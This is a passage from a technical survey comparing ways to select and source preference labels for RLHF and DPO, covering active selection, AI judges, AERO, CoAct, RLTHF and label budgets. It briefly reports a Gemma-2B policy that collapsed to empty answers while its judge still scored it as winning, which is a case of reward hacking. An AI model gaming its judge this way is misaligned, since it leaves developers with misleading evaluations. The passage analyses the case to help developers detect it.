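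The labels came from several judges: DeBERTa, a weak reward model, Skywork, a strong one, Beaver, which specialises in safety, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The same judge then compared the trained policy with the supervised model it started from. The researchers also measured how the policy's average accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks. These are some of the results, averaged over three runs:

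| Task and policy | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| General instructions, Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
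| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |

Across all 27 combinations of task, policy and judge, random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 and selected pairs in 10. Random pairs also did better in all six comparisons with a GPT-5 judge. When GPT-5 itself was the judge, the policy trained on selected pairs did slightly worse than the supervised model it started from. "No reliable gain" therefore understates the problem, because this selection rule sometimes did harm.

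The paper's main argument for selection is that it prevented collapses in Gemma-2B, the most fragile of the models, on the harmlessness task. Gemma-2B's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 10 points under Beaver and 12 under DeBERTa with random pairs, but barely changed with selected pairs.

The other results make this benefit less certain. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random pairs and three of the 27 with selected pairs. One of those three was again Gemma-2B, on general instructions. The spread between runs suggests that a single bad run out of three caused most of these falls. That would mean about six bad runs out of 81 with random pairs and three with selected pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

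The collapses also show that a win rate can mislead when the same model both labels and evaluates. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, answers averaged 206 characters at the start, but by update 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. Beaver still preferred the policy to its starting model more than 70% of the time. A developer can catch this by tracking answer length and reading a few answers.

### What the extra computing costs

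Selection took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 seconds for random choice, because the selection rule has to generate and score many answers that nobody will label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* cites this 20-fold overhead as a reason to avoid selection.

The overhead matters much less if people supply the labels. Assuming a processor rents for $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds would cost about 14 cents. If a cycle covers 64 comparisons at 17 cents each, as in an earlier example of crowd labelling, the labels cost $10.88. Saving one label per cycle would cover the cost of selection, but this rule saved none, which is a stronger argument against it than the overhead.

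### Pairs with a large difference in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* tested several selection rules on the same prompts. For each prompt, 30 open models each wrote an answer, and an ensemble of reward models estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. Each rule then picked two answers for a large language model to judge. The researchers used the resulting datasets to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

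Two proposed rules look for pairs of answers with a large difference in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling picks one member of the ensemble at random and takes the answer it scores highest, then picks another member and takes the answer it scores lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest difference between the most optimistic estimate for one answer and the most pessimistic estimate for the other. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

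| How the pairs were chosen | DPO policy, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax (most uncertain preference) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Large Qwen model against small one, no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

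The researchers consider a difference meaningful if it is at least 0.008 for the policy or 0.02 for the reward model. By that standard, infomax and double Thompson sampling were worse than random selection for DPO. Double Thompson sampling tended to pair two strong answers, so DPO had little contrast to learn from. The two large-gap rules did much better, and policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random ones.

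But it isn't clear how much of this saving comes from the labels. The best DPO result needed no judge, because it used pairs like Olmo 3's and assumed that the larger Qwen model writes the better answer. When the winner is that predictable, a label adds little to what the developer already knew. The large-gap rules may therefore work because they select good training examples, not because the labels are informative.

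The assumption failed for the reward model, where the Qwen pairs did far worse than random ones, so the labels or the variety of answers clearly mattered there. Random pairs did fairly well, and even the better selection rules needed about 40,000 labels to match a reward model trained on the full random dataset.

The ranking also depended on the loss. Random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, than with DPO itself, but they needed large datasets. The large-gap rules were still among the best and needed fewer labels.

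These results count against Zhao and Jun's argument that near-ties are the most informative pairs for a reward model. The way the judge chose winners may explain the results. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities and preferred the one with the higher average, so one arbitrary point in a single rating could decide a near-tie. Collecting a few hundred repeated labels from people on near-ties would show whether human choices have the same problem.

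### Can random prompts miss something important?

The experiments so far mostly concern which outputs to pair. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) argue against choosing prompts at random.

In one constructed example, all but one of N prompts give the same information about the reward. Suppose the reward depends on detail and accuracy, and accuracy matters more. On the ordinary prompts, the two answers differ only in detail, and the more detailed one is better. On the remaining prompt, the better answer is less detailed but more accurate. A developer who never labels that prompt learns to prefer detail and picks the wrong answer for it.

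With T random labels and N prompts, the chance of this failure is at least 1 − 2T/N. For 1,000 labels and 100,000 prompts, that is at least 98%. More labels don't help until T is a large fraction of N, because each one is likely to provide the same information as the others.

Das and colleagues' rule, APO, selects the prompt and pair whose features the earlier labels have covered least. In the example, it would label the odd prompt first or second. They prove that the rule's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, apart from logarithmic terms. But their bound, like XPO's, contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards.

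The argument depends on measuring a policy by its worst prompt. In the construction, the wrong answer lowers the reward by log(N − 1), or 11.5 with 100,000 prompts, but the average loss over all the prompts is only about 0.0001. A developer who cares about the average user can ignore that loss, but one whose rare prompts include medical emergencies should deliberately label some of those prompts, however the rest are chosen.

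Das and colleagues also ran two small experiments. In the first, GPT-2 wrote film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the labels. A reward model trained on 250 selected pairs was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random pairs. Policies trained with selected labels won about 60% of comparisons against those trained with random ones.

The second experiment used Gemma-2B and Anthropic's chatbot data, and the result was again about 60% to 40%. But the researchers built the training set to show why selection matters. They sorted pairs by how much a separate reward model's scores differed, then took 4,500 of the 8,000 pairs from the group with the smallest differences. Near-ties therefore made up 56% of the set, compared with about 43% of the original data. The result shows that selection can help when a pool has many ambiguous pairs, but it is weaker evidence that selection helps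 with an ordinary pool.

### Tests with human labels

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, tested selection rules using labels from real people, though they trained a classifier rather than a generative model. Six crowdworkers judged whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. The researchers hid 3,800 of the labels and revealed them as each rule chose comments, starting with 30 labels and adding 50 in each of ten rounds.

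They tried four rules, two that pick uncertain comments and two that pick varied ones. None reliably beat random selection across four language models and ten runs of each. The simplest rule, which picks the comments with the highest entropy, came closest. The table gives its macro-F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that weights both classes equally.

| Labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | Average |
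|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 at random | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 | 0.691 |
| 530 by entropy | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 | 0.707 |
| All 3,800 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.732 |

The average gain of 0.016 is 39% of the gain from buying all 3,800 labels. If accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels, random selection would need about 1,140 labels to reach 0.707, roughly twice as many as were selected. The gain could still be partly due to chance, so Hakimi and colleagues are right not to call it reliable.

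The pool may also have made it harder for a selection rule to beat random selection. A language model had already removed comments that had nothing to do with immigration, so random selection no longer wasted labels on them. An unfiltered pool would leave a selection rule more room to improve on random selection.

In this test, as in the earlier ones on stored comparisons, people had labelled the pairs before any rule selected them. In a live system, a rule that selects disputed pairs would give labellers a stream of difficult decisions, and they might tire or start relying on shortcuts.

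Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often give an answer without having a real preference. In two datasets, they found that the resulting inconsistency was biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts. A simulator like the one at DeepMind adds random noise, which averages out over many labels, but a consistent bias does not, and a rule that selects disputed pairs could collect more of it.

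As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the DeepMind comparison using human labels. The most important comparison is between random and selected pairs when both methods are online. At 17 cents a label, 20,000 labels for each method would cost only about $6,800 in total, although labels for long answers or expert subjects would cost far more.

### What could explain the disagreement

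The experiments differ in what the labels train and where the outputs come from, as well as in the rule itself.

| Experiment | What the labels train | Source of the outputs | Pairs selected | Compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | A reward model, which trains the policy | Current policy | Most disputed | Better |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | The policy, with DPO | Current policy | Largest gap, according to the policy | No better, often worse |
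| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | The policy, with DPO | 30 other models | Most uncertain | Worse |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | The policy, with DPO | 30 other models | Largest gap, according to an ensemble | Much better |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | A reward model | 30 other models | Most uncertain | About the same |
| Das and colleagues | A reward model, which trains the policy | Fixed pairs | Least familiar features | Better |

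Whether selected labels beat random ones seems to depend mostly on whether there is a reward model. A label on a disputed pair corrects the reward model, which then scores thousands of other outputs. DPO trains directly on the labelled pair, and a pair of similar answers makes a poor training example even if its label is informative.

Asghari and colleagues' method buys labels on the most disputed pairs, but it also trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs, which are usually far apart in quality. This fits *ActiveUltraFeedback*'s finding that DPO learns poorly from uncertain pairs and well from pairs with a large quality gap. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by keeping the selection rule fixed and changing only whether the labels train a reward model or train the policy directly.

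A rule that looks for large gaps failed in *Random Is Hard to Beat* but succeeded in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, perhaps because the second had better estimates of the gaps. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used a separate ensemble to compare answers from 30 models of very different ability, where large gaps are common and easy to recognise. Muldrew and colleagues' rule uses the policy to judge its own answers, and in Tang and colleagues' experiments policies did no better than chance at that. If the estimated gaps are mostly noise, the rule selects almost at random, with extra computation and perhaps some bias.

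*Random Is Hard to Beat* gives another possible explanation: modern models need so little adjustment that training on any fresh outputs is enough. The DeepMind result is evidence against this, because selection helped a 9-billion-parameter model that was also learning from its own outputs. The largest model in *Random Is Hard to Beat* had 7 billion parameters, so size alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results.

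The number of labels may matter more. In DeepMind's curves, the gain over offline training shrinks from 10 at 20,000 labels to about 4 at 10,000, and part of that gain comes from training online. *Random Is Hard to Beat* used online training in both arms, so even a rule as good as DeepMind's might have shown only a small advantage at that budget.

Small tests can miss such an advantage. In several of the more stable comparisons in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 2 points. If the exponent b were 0.1, a rule that needed only a third as many labels as random selection would raise a win rate of 70% to only 73% with the same number of labels. A null result from three runs is therefore weak evidence that a rule is no better than random, though this doesn't support a rule that did worse than random in most settings.

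### Running the comparison before paying for selection

A developer can test a selection rule on a small part of the labeling budget. After a shared first batch of randomly chosen pairs, the developer picks half of the next batch at random and half with the rule. The developer then trains one policy on each half, from the same starting model and with the same settings, and people compare the two policies' answers to new prompts.

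The policy trained on selected labels and the one trained on random labels must both learn from outputs of equally recent versions of themselves. Otherwise, the benefit of fresher labels would be mistaken for a benefit of selection. *AERO* (2026), which selects by disagreement within an ensemble, includes a passive online method among its baselines for this kind of comparison. The test prompts should be a random sample of what users ask, because a selection rule that favours unusual prompts could improve results only on those prompts.

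The main difficulty is that the test needs many comparisons. If selected labels are as useful as three times as many random ones, and the resulting policies beat the starting model 73% and 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the better policy will win only 54% of direct comparisons with the other. With 400 comparisons the standard error is 2.5 points, too large to reliably detect a 4-point difference from an even split. With 2,000 it is 1.1 points, but that includes only the variation from the choice of test prompts, and results also vary between training runs. A developer with 5,000 labels to spend would use a large part of them to find out whether selection works, and would probably do better to label random pairs of fresh outputs. With 200,000 labels to buy, the test would cost about 1% of the budget.

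## Deciding which labels a machine can supply

People will never see most of a policy's outputs, however the developer picks which ones to label, but a machine can judge some of those they miss. A language model can judge every pair, the project's own reward model can label the pairs it scores with high confidence, or a rule can send each pair to either a person or a machine. Machine labels are so cheap that the choice usually depends less on price than on what kind of mistakes the machine makes and whether anyone would notice them.

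### A machine judge for every pair

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used no new human labels in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At every step, the policy wrote two answers to a prompt, a language model chose the better one, and the researchers trained the policy on that choice with DPO. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because judges often favour an answer for its position. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L.

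Human raters then compared the machine-judged policy with one trained by offline DPO on existing human labels. For Reddit summaries, they preferred the machine-judged policy 64% of the time and the offline one 8%; the rest were ties. The figures were 59% and 20% for helpfulness, and 60% and 4% for harmlessness.

This comparison changes two things at once, since the machine-judged policy also had fresh outputs to learn from. The researchers repeated the summary experiment with smaller judges, which helps to separate the two effects. These are the machine-judged policy's win rates, according to Gemini Pro:

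| Judge | Against the supervised model | Against offline DPO on human labels | Against RLHF on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS, the same size as the policy | 82% | 36% | 50% |
| PaLM 2-S | 87% | 47% | 64% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95% | 82% | 87% |

Only the policy trained with the largest judge beat offline DPO, so fresh outputs didn't make up for a weak judge. Human raters viewed the smallest judge's policy more favorably, scoring it 3.41 out of 5, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO.

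Labeling fresh outputs with PaLM 2-L directly also worked better than labeling them with a reward model trained on AI feedback. The policy trained with the reward model won less than 30% of comparisons against the policy trained with PaLM 2-L's labels.

A machine judge is easy to redirect. Guo and colleagues simply told theirs to prefer helpful and very short answers, whereas the same change with human labels would have required buying a new dataset. The policy's average answer length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, but quality also fell from 4.08 to 3.26, barely above the supervised model's 3.19.

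In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma et al. (2024) found that the gains from AI feedback came almost entirely from using a judge that was stronger than the model that wrote the supervised training answers. Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers did better than the existing methods that used GPT-4 as a judge. A developer with access to a strong judge should therefore first check whether the simpler method of fine-tuning on its answers works just as well.

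### How AERO divides the work

*AERO* keeps an outside labeller but calls on it only for prompts that divide an ensemble of reward models. Each round has 128 prompts and goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes 20 answers to each prompt.
2. Each of the ensemble's 20 members votes for the answer it scores highest.
3. The system computes the vote entropy of each prompt, −Σ p · log p, where p is an answer's share of the votes.
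4. It sets a threshold that splits the batch into disputed and settled prompts.
5. For a disputed prompt, it takes the favourite of one randomly chosen member and pairs it with the answer whose comparison against that favourite divides the ensemble most. The labeller judges this pair.
6. For a settled prompt, it takes the pair with the most confident average prediction and uses that prediction as a synthetic label.
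7. The policy trains on both sets of labels with DPO. The ensemble trains only on the labeller's.

Vote entropy is 0 when the vote is unanimous. In one run, the median prompt scored 0.41, about a 17–3 split, and a tenth of prompts scored above 1.04, roughly a 10–6–4 split. Disagreement about how bad the poor answers are can distort rules based on the variance between two answers, but it doesn't affect vote entropy.

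The threshold comes from Otsu's method, which engineers developed for separating dark from light areas of an image. It chooses the split that maximises

w₀ · w₁ · (u₀ − u₁)²

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of prompts on each side and u₀ and u₁ are their average scores. Suppose six prompts score 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Splitting them in the middle gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.16, while moving the split by one prompt in either direction gives only 0.10. The last three prompts therefore go to the labeller. Because each batch sets its own threshold, the share sent to the labeller ranged from 19% to 66%.

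Two precautions protect the synthetic labels. The labeller handles every prompt in the first eight rounds, because the ensemble starts with random weights and its votes mean nothing yet. After that, the system drops any pair for which the typical member's predicted preference is between 29% and 71%, which is close to a toss-up.

### Why synthetic labels never train the ensemble

Suppose the ensemble gives answer A an 80% chance of winning. The synthetic label records only that A won, so training the ensemble on it would push the 80% towards 100% even though nobody had checked the answer. The members would also agree more with each other, which would lower vote entropy. Similar prompts would then appear not to need human labels, so the labeller would be less likely to see any mistake.

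The policy can still learn from the same label, because it hasn't yet learned everything the ensemble has. If the label is wrong, the policy learns the error, but the ensemble is unaffected. Later labels from the labeller can correct the ensemble, which then produces better synthetic labels for the policy.

Such errors were common. In a separate run, the researchers showed the labeller 6,381 pairs that already had synthetic labels, and it agreed with only 76.4% of those labels. Agreement among the members is therefore a weak guarantee that a label is correct, even on the pairs where they are most confident.

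### What AERO saved

The researchers compared AERO with online DPO, which sends every pair to the labeller, and two methods that explore more actively. COPO gives the policy a bonus for unfamiliar outputs. SEA also uses an ensemble and synthetic labels, though only about 29% of prompts in the main experiment had synthetic labels. The table gives final scores on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, with the number of labels in brackets.

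| Method | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.1 | 8.1 | 29.7 |
| Online DPO | 12.9 (64,000) | 8.8 (64,000) | 40.5 (38,400) |
| COPO | 12.5 (64,000) | 11.1 (64,000) | 38.9 (38,400) |
| SEA | 14.2 (45,300) | 11.5 (45,300) | 44.4 (27,300) |
| AERO | 15.3 (31,500) | 11.7 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

AERO used less than half as many labels as online DPO and 30% to 40% fewer than SEA. Its scores were clearly better than SEA's only on Qwen. The 8-billion-parameter results come from single runs. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, AERO's style-adjusted score of 17.2 was about the same as online DPO's 17.7 and the untrained model's 17.0.

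Choosing the same share of prompts for the labeller at random gave a lower average win rate at every budget, so the votes helped to choose the right prompts. But the threshold seems to send too many prompts to the labeller. In a single run that sent only the most disputed 15%, the policy reached a 66% win rate against its starting model with 10,400 labels, while AERO reached about 64% with 27,000.

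As with other selection rules, the extra computing would cost little compared with human labels. Over three runs with the smallest model, AERO took about 93 more processor-hours than online DPO and saved 110,000 labels. At $3 per processor-hour, the extra computing would cost about a quarter of a cent per label saved.

But AERO's labels came from Skywork, itself a reward model, which always gives the same answer to the same question. Skywork also judged the win rates. With human labellers, the ensemble would split on some prompts because the labels themselves conflict, and it isn't known how well its votes would then identify the prompts worth paying to label.

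### CoAct and confident mistakes

For questions with a definite answer, a policy can label its own outputs by counting how often it reaches each answer. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) had the policy answer each question eight times, then treated the most common answer as preferred and the rarest as rejected. Questions with little agreement among the eight answers went to a labeller, and most of the others kept the policy's own label.

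A policy can also give the same wrong answer eight times. To catch this, CoAct sends the labeller some questions that the policy answers consistently but that are unlike those it has already answered correctly. In the last round, the policy's label was wrong for 83% to 87% of the questions chosen this way. Selecting only questions with inconsistent answers would probably have missed them.

CoAct used 300 labels in each of four rounds. None came from people. GPT-5 gave them with the correct answers in front of it, although it did about as well without them. The researchers measured quality by accuracy on test questions, and these are the results for Llama3-8B:

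| Training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) | WebInstruct (physics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 4.6% | 7.7% |
| Labeller only, random questions | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Labeller only, best rival selection rule | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| Labeller only, CoAct's selection | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Full CoAct | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

CoAct's rule for choosing questions did worse than the best rival rule when the policy learned only from the labeller's answers. CoAct's lead came from the self-labelled pairs and from new questions that the policy modelled on ones it had answered correctly. These results are good evidence for mixing in machine labels on questions with right answers, but they don't show that counting answers would work for tone or helpfulness.

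### RLTHF and the 6% figure

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used people to correct a dataset that GPT-4o had labelled. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and sorted the pairs by how strongly it agreed with each label. Strong agreement meant the label was probably right. Where the reward model strongly disagreed, they reversed the label without human review. People judged the pairs close to the cut-off for reversal. The researchers then trained a new reward model and repeated the process.

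The method used human labels for 6% of Anthropic's chatbot comparisons, or about 9,700, and 7% of the Reddit summaries, or about 6,500. The reward model's accuracy on new chatbot pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. The researchers then trained policies with DPO, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their outputs with the supervised model's:

| Labels | Chatbot answers | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
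| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with people on a chosen 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only, as first given | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| People only, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF appears to beat complete human labelling with a small fraction of the work, but its "human" labels came from a set that had been corrected using the whole human dataset. Before the experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels, reversed those it disagreed with (25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the summary labels), and treated the result as the truth. A developer who bought labels for only 6% of the pairs couldn't correct them this way, and would be requesting labels for the difficult pairs, where people are most likely to make mistakes.

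The tests that removed parts of the method are more useful. With no human labels, five rounds of retraining on the machine's own corrections left accuracy on the chatbot data at about 75%, where it began. Adding human labels alone barely raised it, as a few correct labels can easily have little effect among thousands of wrong ones. Accuracy rose to 87.7% only when the researchers also repeated each human label four times and left out the machine labels they trusted least.

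### A worked cost example

Assume that a human label costs $1 and is wrong 10% of the time, while a machine label costs 1 cent and is wrong 25% of the time. CoAct's researchers proved a result about mixing the two, which implies that a machine label with error rate e is worth

(1 − 2e)² of an error-free label

If we extend the same formula to people, a machine label is worth 0.25 of an error-free label and a human label is worth 0.64. Matching one error-free label then costs 4 cents with machine labels and $1.56 with human labels, so on these numbers a developer should never pay a person.

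However, the theorem assumes that the machine's errors are random. Suppose instead that a fifth of 10,000 pairs are disputed. The machine is wrong on 45% of the disputed pairs and 20% of the rest, while people are wrong on 20% and 7.5%, respectively. The overall error rates are still 25% for the machine and 10% for people.

| Who labels | Cost | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| People, all pairs | $10,000 | 1,000 |
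| Machine, all pairs | $100 | 2,500 |
| People on a random fifth, machine on the rest | $2,080 | 2,200 |
| People on the disputed fifth, machine on the rest | $2,100 | 2,000 |

Sending people the disputed pairs removes 500 errors at $4 per error, while sending them random pairs removes 300 at $6.60 per error. The advantage is modest because people also find the disputed pairs difficult. Of the 2,000 errors that remain after people label the disputed pairs, 1,600 are on undisputed pairs.

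### Errors that do not average out

The main objection to machine labels is that a machine tends to make the same mistake every time, so counting its wrong labels understates the problem. If 101 labellers each have an independent 25% chance of error on the same pair, the majority will almost certainly be right, but 101 labels from a machine judge that always picks the longer answer are no better than one. Training a reward model on more of that judge's labels only makes it favour longer answers more strongly.

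People have biases too, including for longer answers, but different people don't share all of them. In Guo and colleagues' tests, PaLM 2-L agreed with human labels 69% to 73% of the time, close to the 73% agreement between InstructGPT's labellers, so by that measure it was about as good as one person. But asking ten people can average out some of their individual biases, while ten copies of one model would mostly repeat each other. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by pooling the judgements of several language models, though this can't remove mistakes that the models share.

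The evidence on trained models is mixed. Guo and colleagues' policy did better with machine labels, but *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Mohta and colleagues in which models trained on machine labels consistently did worse than those trained on human labels.

### Auditing the machine

The basic safeguard, as with an overconfident ensemble, is to have people relabel a random sample of the pairs the machine labeled, including pairs it labeled with high confidence.

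Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, turned such a sample into a guarantee. Their rule sends easy cases to a cheap model, harder ones to a slower model that reasons at length, and the hardest to a person. To decide where to draw the lines, they use a random sample with human labels and calculate an upper limit on the error:

limit = error in the sample + 1.645 · s / √m

where s is the standard deviation of the errors, m is the sample size and 1.645 gives 95% confidence. They then choose the cheapest division of work whose limit is below the target. With a target of 5% and a sample of 500, a division with 15 errors has a limit of 4.3% and passes. One with 20 errors has a limit of 5.4% and fails. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, this cut the cost of labelling by 78.5% with errors below 5%.

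Preferences need a different target, because the method treats the human label as the truth. If the better output wins only 84% of human comparisons, even a perfect judge would disagree with a single label 16% of the time. A developer can allow for this by having two people label each of 400 audit pairs. If the two people agree 73% of the time, and the machine agrees with each of them just as often, it is about as accurate as one person. If the machine agrees with each of them only 60% of the time, it is probably right about 65% of the time, while each person is right 84% of the time. This calculation assumes that people and the machine make unrelated mistakes, so the machine will look more accurate than it is if both favour long answers.

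The same sample can expose biases in the machine's labels. Suppose the machine chooses the longer answer in 70% of the pairs and people do so in 55%. With 400 pairs, that gap is far too large to be chance, so the developer should change the judge's instructions or stop using it on pairs that differ greatly in length.

### Where to keep human labels

Human labels are most useful where the machine has no reliable examples to work from. CoAct's results suggest giving people the prompts least like those already checked, even if the machine's confidence is high. When a product gains a new kind of user or task, the developer can send all prompts of that kind to people at first, as AERO does in its opening rounds, and have the machine label them only after an audit.

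A few human labels can also guide many machine labels. For Skywork-Reward-V2, people labelled a trusted set of pairs, which the researchers used to find where the reward model failed. Language models then labelled pairs similar to those it got wrong, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. After eight rounds, the researchers had about a million pairs. They then continued without human labellers and ended with 26 million. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a related design, in which an expert's written comments guide a cheaper judge, though its tests used Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert instead of a person.

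Contested topics such as politics and religion also need human labels, because a machine judge replaces people's disagreement with a single view that perhaps nobody chose. AERO's filter avoids this by dropping pairs that look close to evenly split, but then the policy learns nothing from them. For the policy to handle these topics well, the developer has to collect several labels per pair from people with different views, and record how the labels split, not only which response won.

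## Setting the label budget

Even if a machine does much of the labelling, the developer still has to decide how many human labels to buy. The number depends mostly on how much the model's behaviour needs to change. About 500 judgements were enough to correct what an image generator draws for a single prompt. For making text more cheerful, a quality that a pretrained model already recognises, 5,000 comparisons worked as well as 20,000. Projects on harder tasks such as summarising have used around 60,000, and general chatbots have used between tens of thousands and a few million. The larger figures mostly reflect what a team could afford, so a developer should treat them as a starting point and measure how much each new batch of labels helps.

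### Label counts since 2020

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) compared several preference datasets in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* and gathered figures from earlier projects, including those below for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries and for Llama 2. Recent datasets range from more than a million labels to fewer than a thousand. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) uses HPDv3, a very large set of image comparisons. Much smaller datasets are used in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on legal answers, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which draws on answers from 87 people about how chatbots should use what they remember about a user.

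| Year | Project or dataset | Labels | What a label was | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 64,000 | A choice between two summaries | Each doubling added about 1.1 points of reward model accuracy |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | An order of four to nine answers | Labellers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time |
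| 2023 | Llama 2 | 2.9 million | A choice between two answers | Reward model accuracy was still rising |
| 2025 | Arena human preference 140k | About 140,000 | A user's choice between two chatbots' answers | A public dataset |
| 2025 | HPDv3 | 1.17 million | A choice between two images | A public dataset |
| 2026 | *LegalRewardBench* | 1,331 | A machine-scored pair that people verified | A test set |
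| 2026 | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 821 | A preference between two answers on a five-point scale | Mainly a test set |

These are the numbers of labels that teams used, but fewer might have worked, so the size of a public dataset is no guide to how many labels a model needs. To find the minimum, researchers also have to train on smaller amounts, as Ziegler and colleagues did when training a model to write cheerful text.

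The counts also aren't directly comparable. InstructGPT's rankings amount to between 200,000 and 1.2 million overlapping comparisons. About half of Llama 2's labels came from existing public datasets. Some labels contain more than a choice. *RightDiff* (2026) uses HelpSteer3, a 2025 dataset in which professional annotators also explained each preference in writing.

### Steering an image generator with 500 judgements

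Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, starts from random noise and removes it in a few dozen steps until a picture that fits the prompt remains. Diffusion-DPO, a version of DPO for such models, used 851,000 human comparisons. Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*, used only 512 judgements per prompt and collected them during training. Each round goes as follows:

1. The generator draws 64 images for the prompt.
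2. A person sorts them into good and bad, then picks the best of the good ones.
3. A small network learns from these choices and gives every image a score.
4. The generator trains on the scores.
5. The next 64 images start from noise similar to the noise that led to good images.

Eight rounds give 512 judgements. Most of the method's efficiency comes from steps 3 and 5.

Step 3 turns a yes-or-no judgement into a graded reward. The network represents each image as a list of numbers, and it learns to place good images closer to the best one than bad images are. In simplified form, it minimises

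loss = max(0, sim(best, bad) − sim(best, good) + 0.5)

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. If a good image has a similarity of 0.8 to the best one and a bad image has 0.5, the loss is 0.2, so training keeps pushing them apart until the gap reaches 0.5. Each image's reward is its similarity to the best image. A good image that is nearly the best therefore earns more than one that is barely acceptable, although the person gave both the same label.

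Step 5 reuses the starting noise, which influences the finished picture. Half of the new images start from the best image's noise with a small random change, and the rest start from the noise behind the good images. On one prompt, this mixture had a success rate of 75%, compared with 71% when every image started from the best image's noise, where some runs also risked settling on a poor picture. Learning was slower when every image started from fresh noise.

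Hiranaka and colleagues tested the scoring network on a prompt for a narcissus beside a spring. Training with the full method, which uses a graded reward, raised the success rate from 40% to 91%. Training on the same 512 judgements with a plain reward of 1 for good images and 0 for bad ones raised it to 78%, about three quarters of the full method's improvement.

These are the success rates for four prompts. DreamBooth fine-tunes the generator on a few example images, and PickScore is a reward model trained on 584,000 general comparisons.

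| Prompt | Original model | Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | DreamBooth, four images | Training with PickScore | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35% | 48% | 48% | 71% | 81% |
| A black cat inside a cardboard box | 42% | 37% | 45% | 56% | 75% |
| A narcissus by a spring, with its reflection | 41% | 28% | 85% | 62% | 91% |
| Mountains seen from a train window | 41% | 94% | 92% | 38% | 99.5% |

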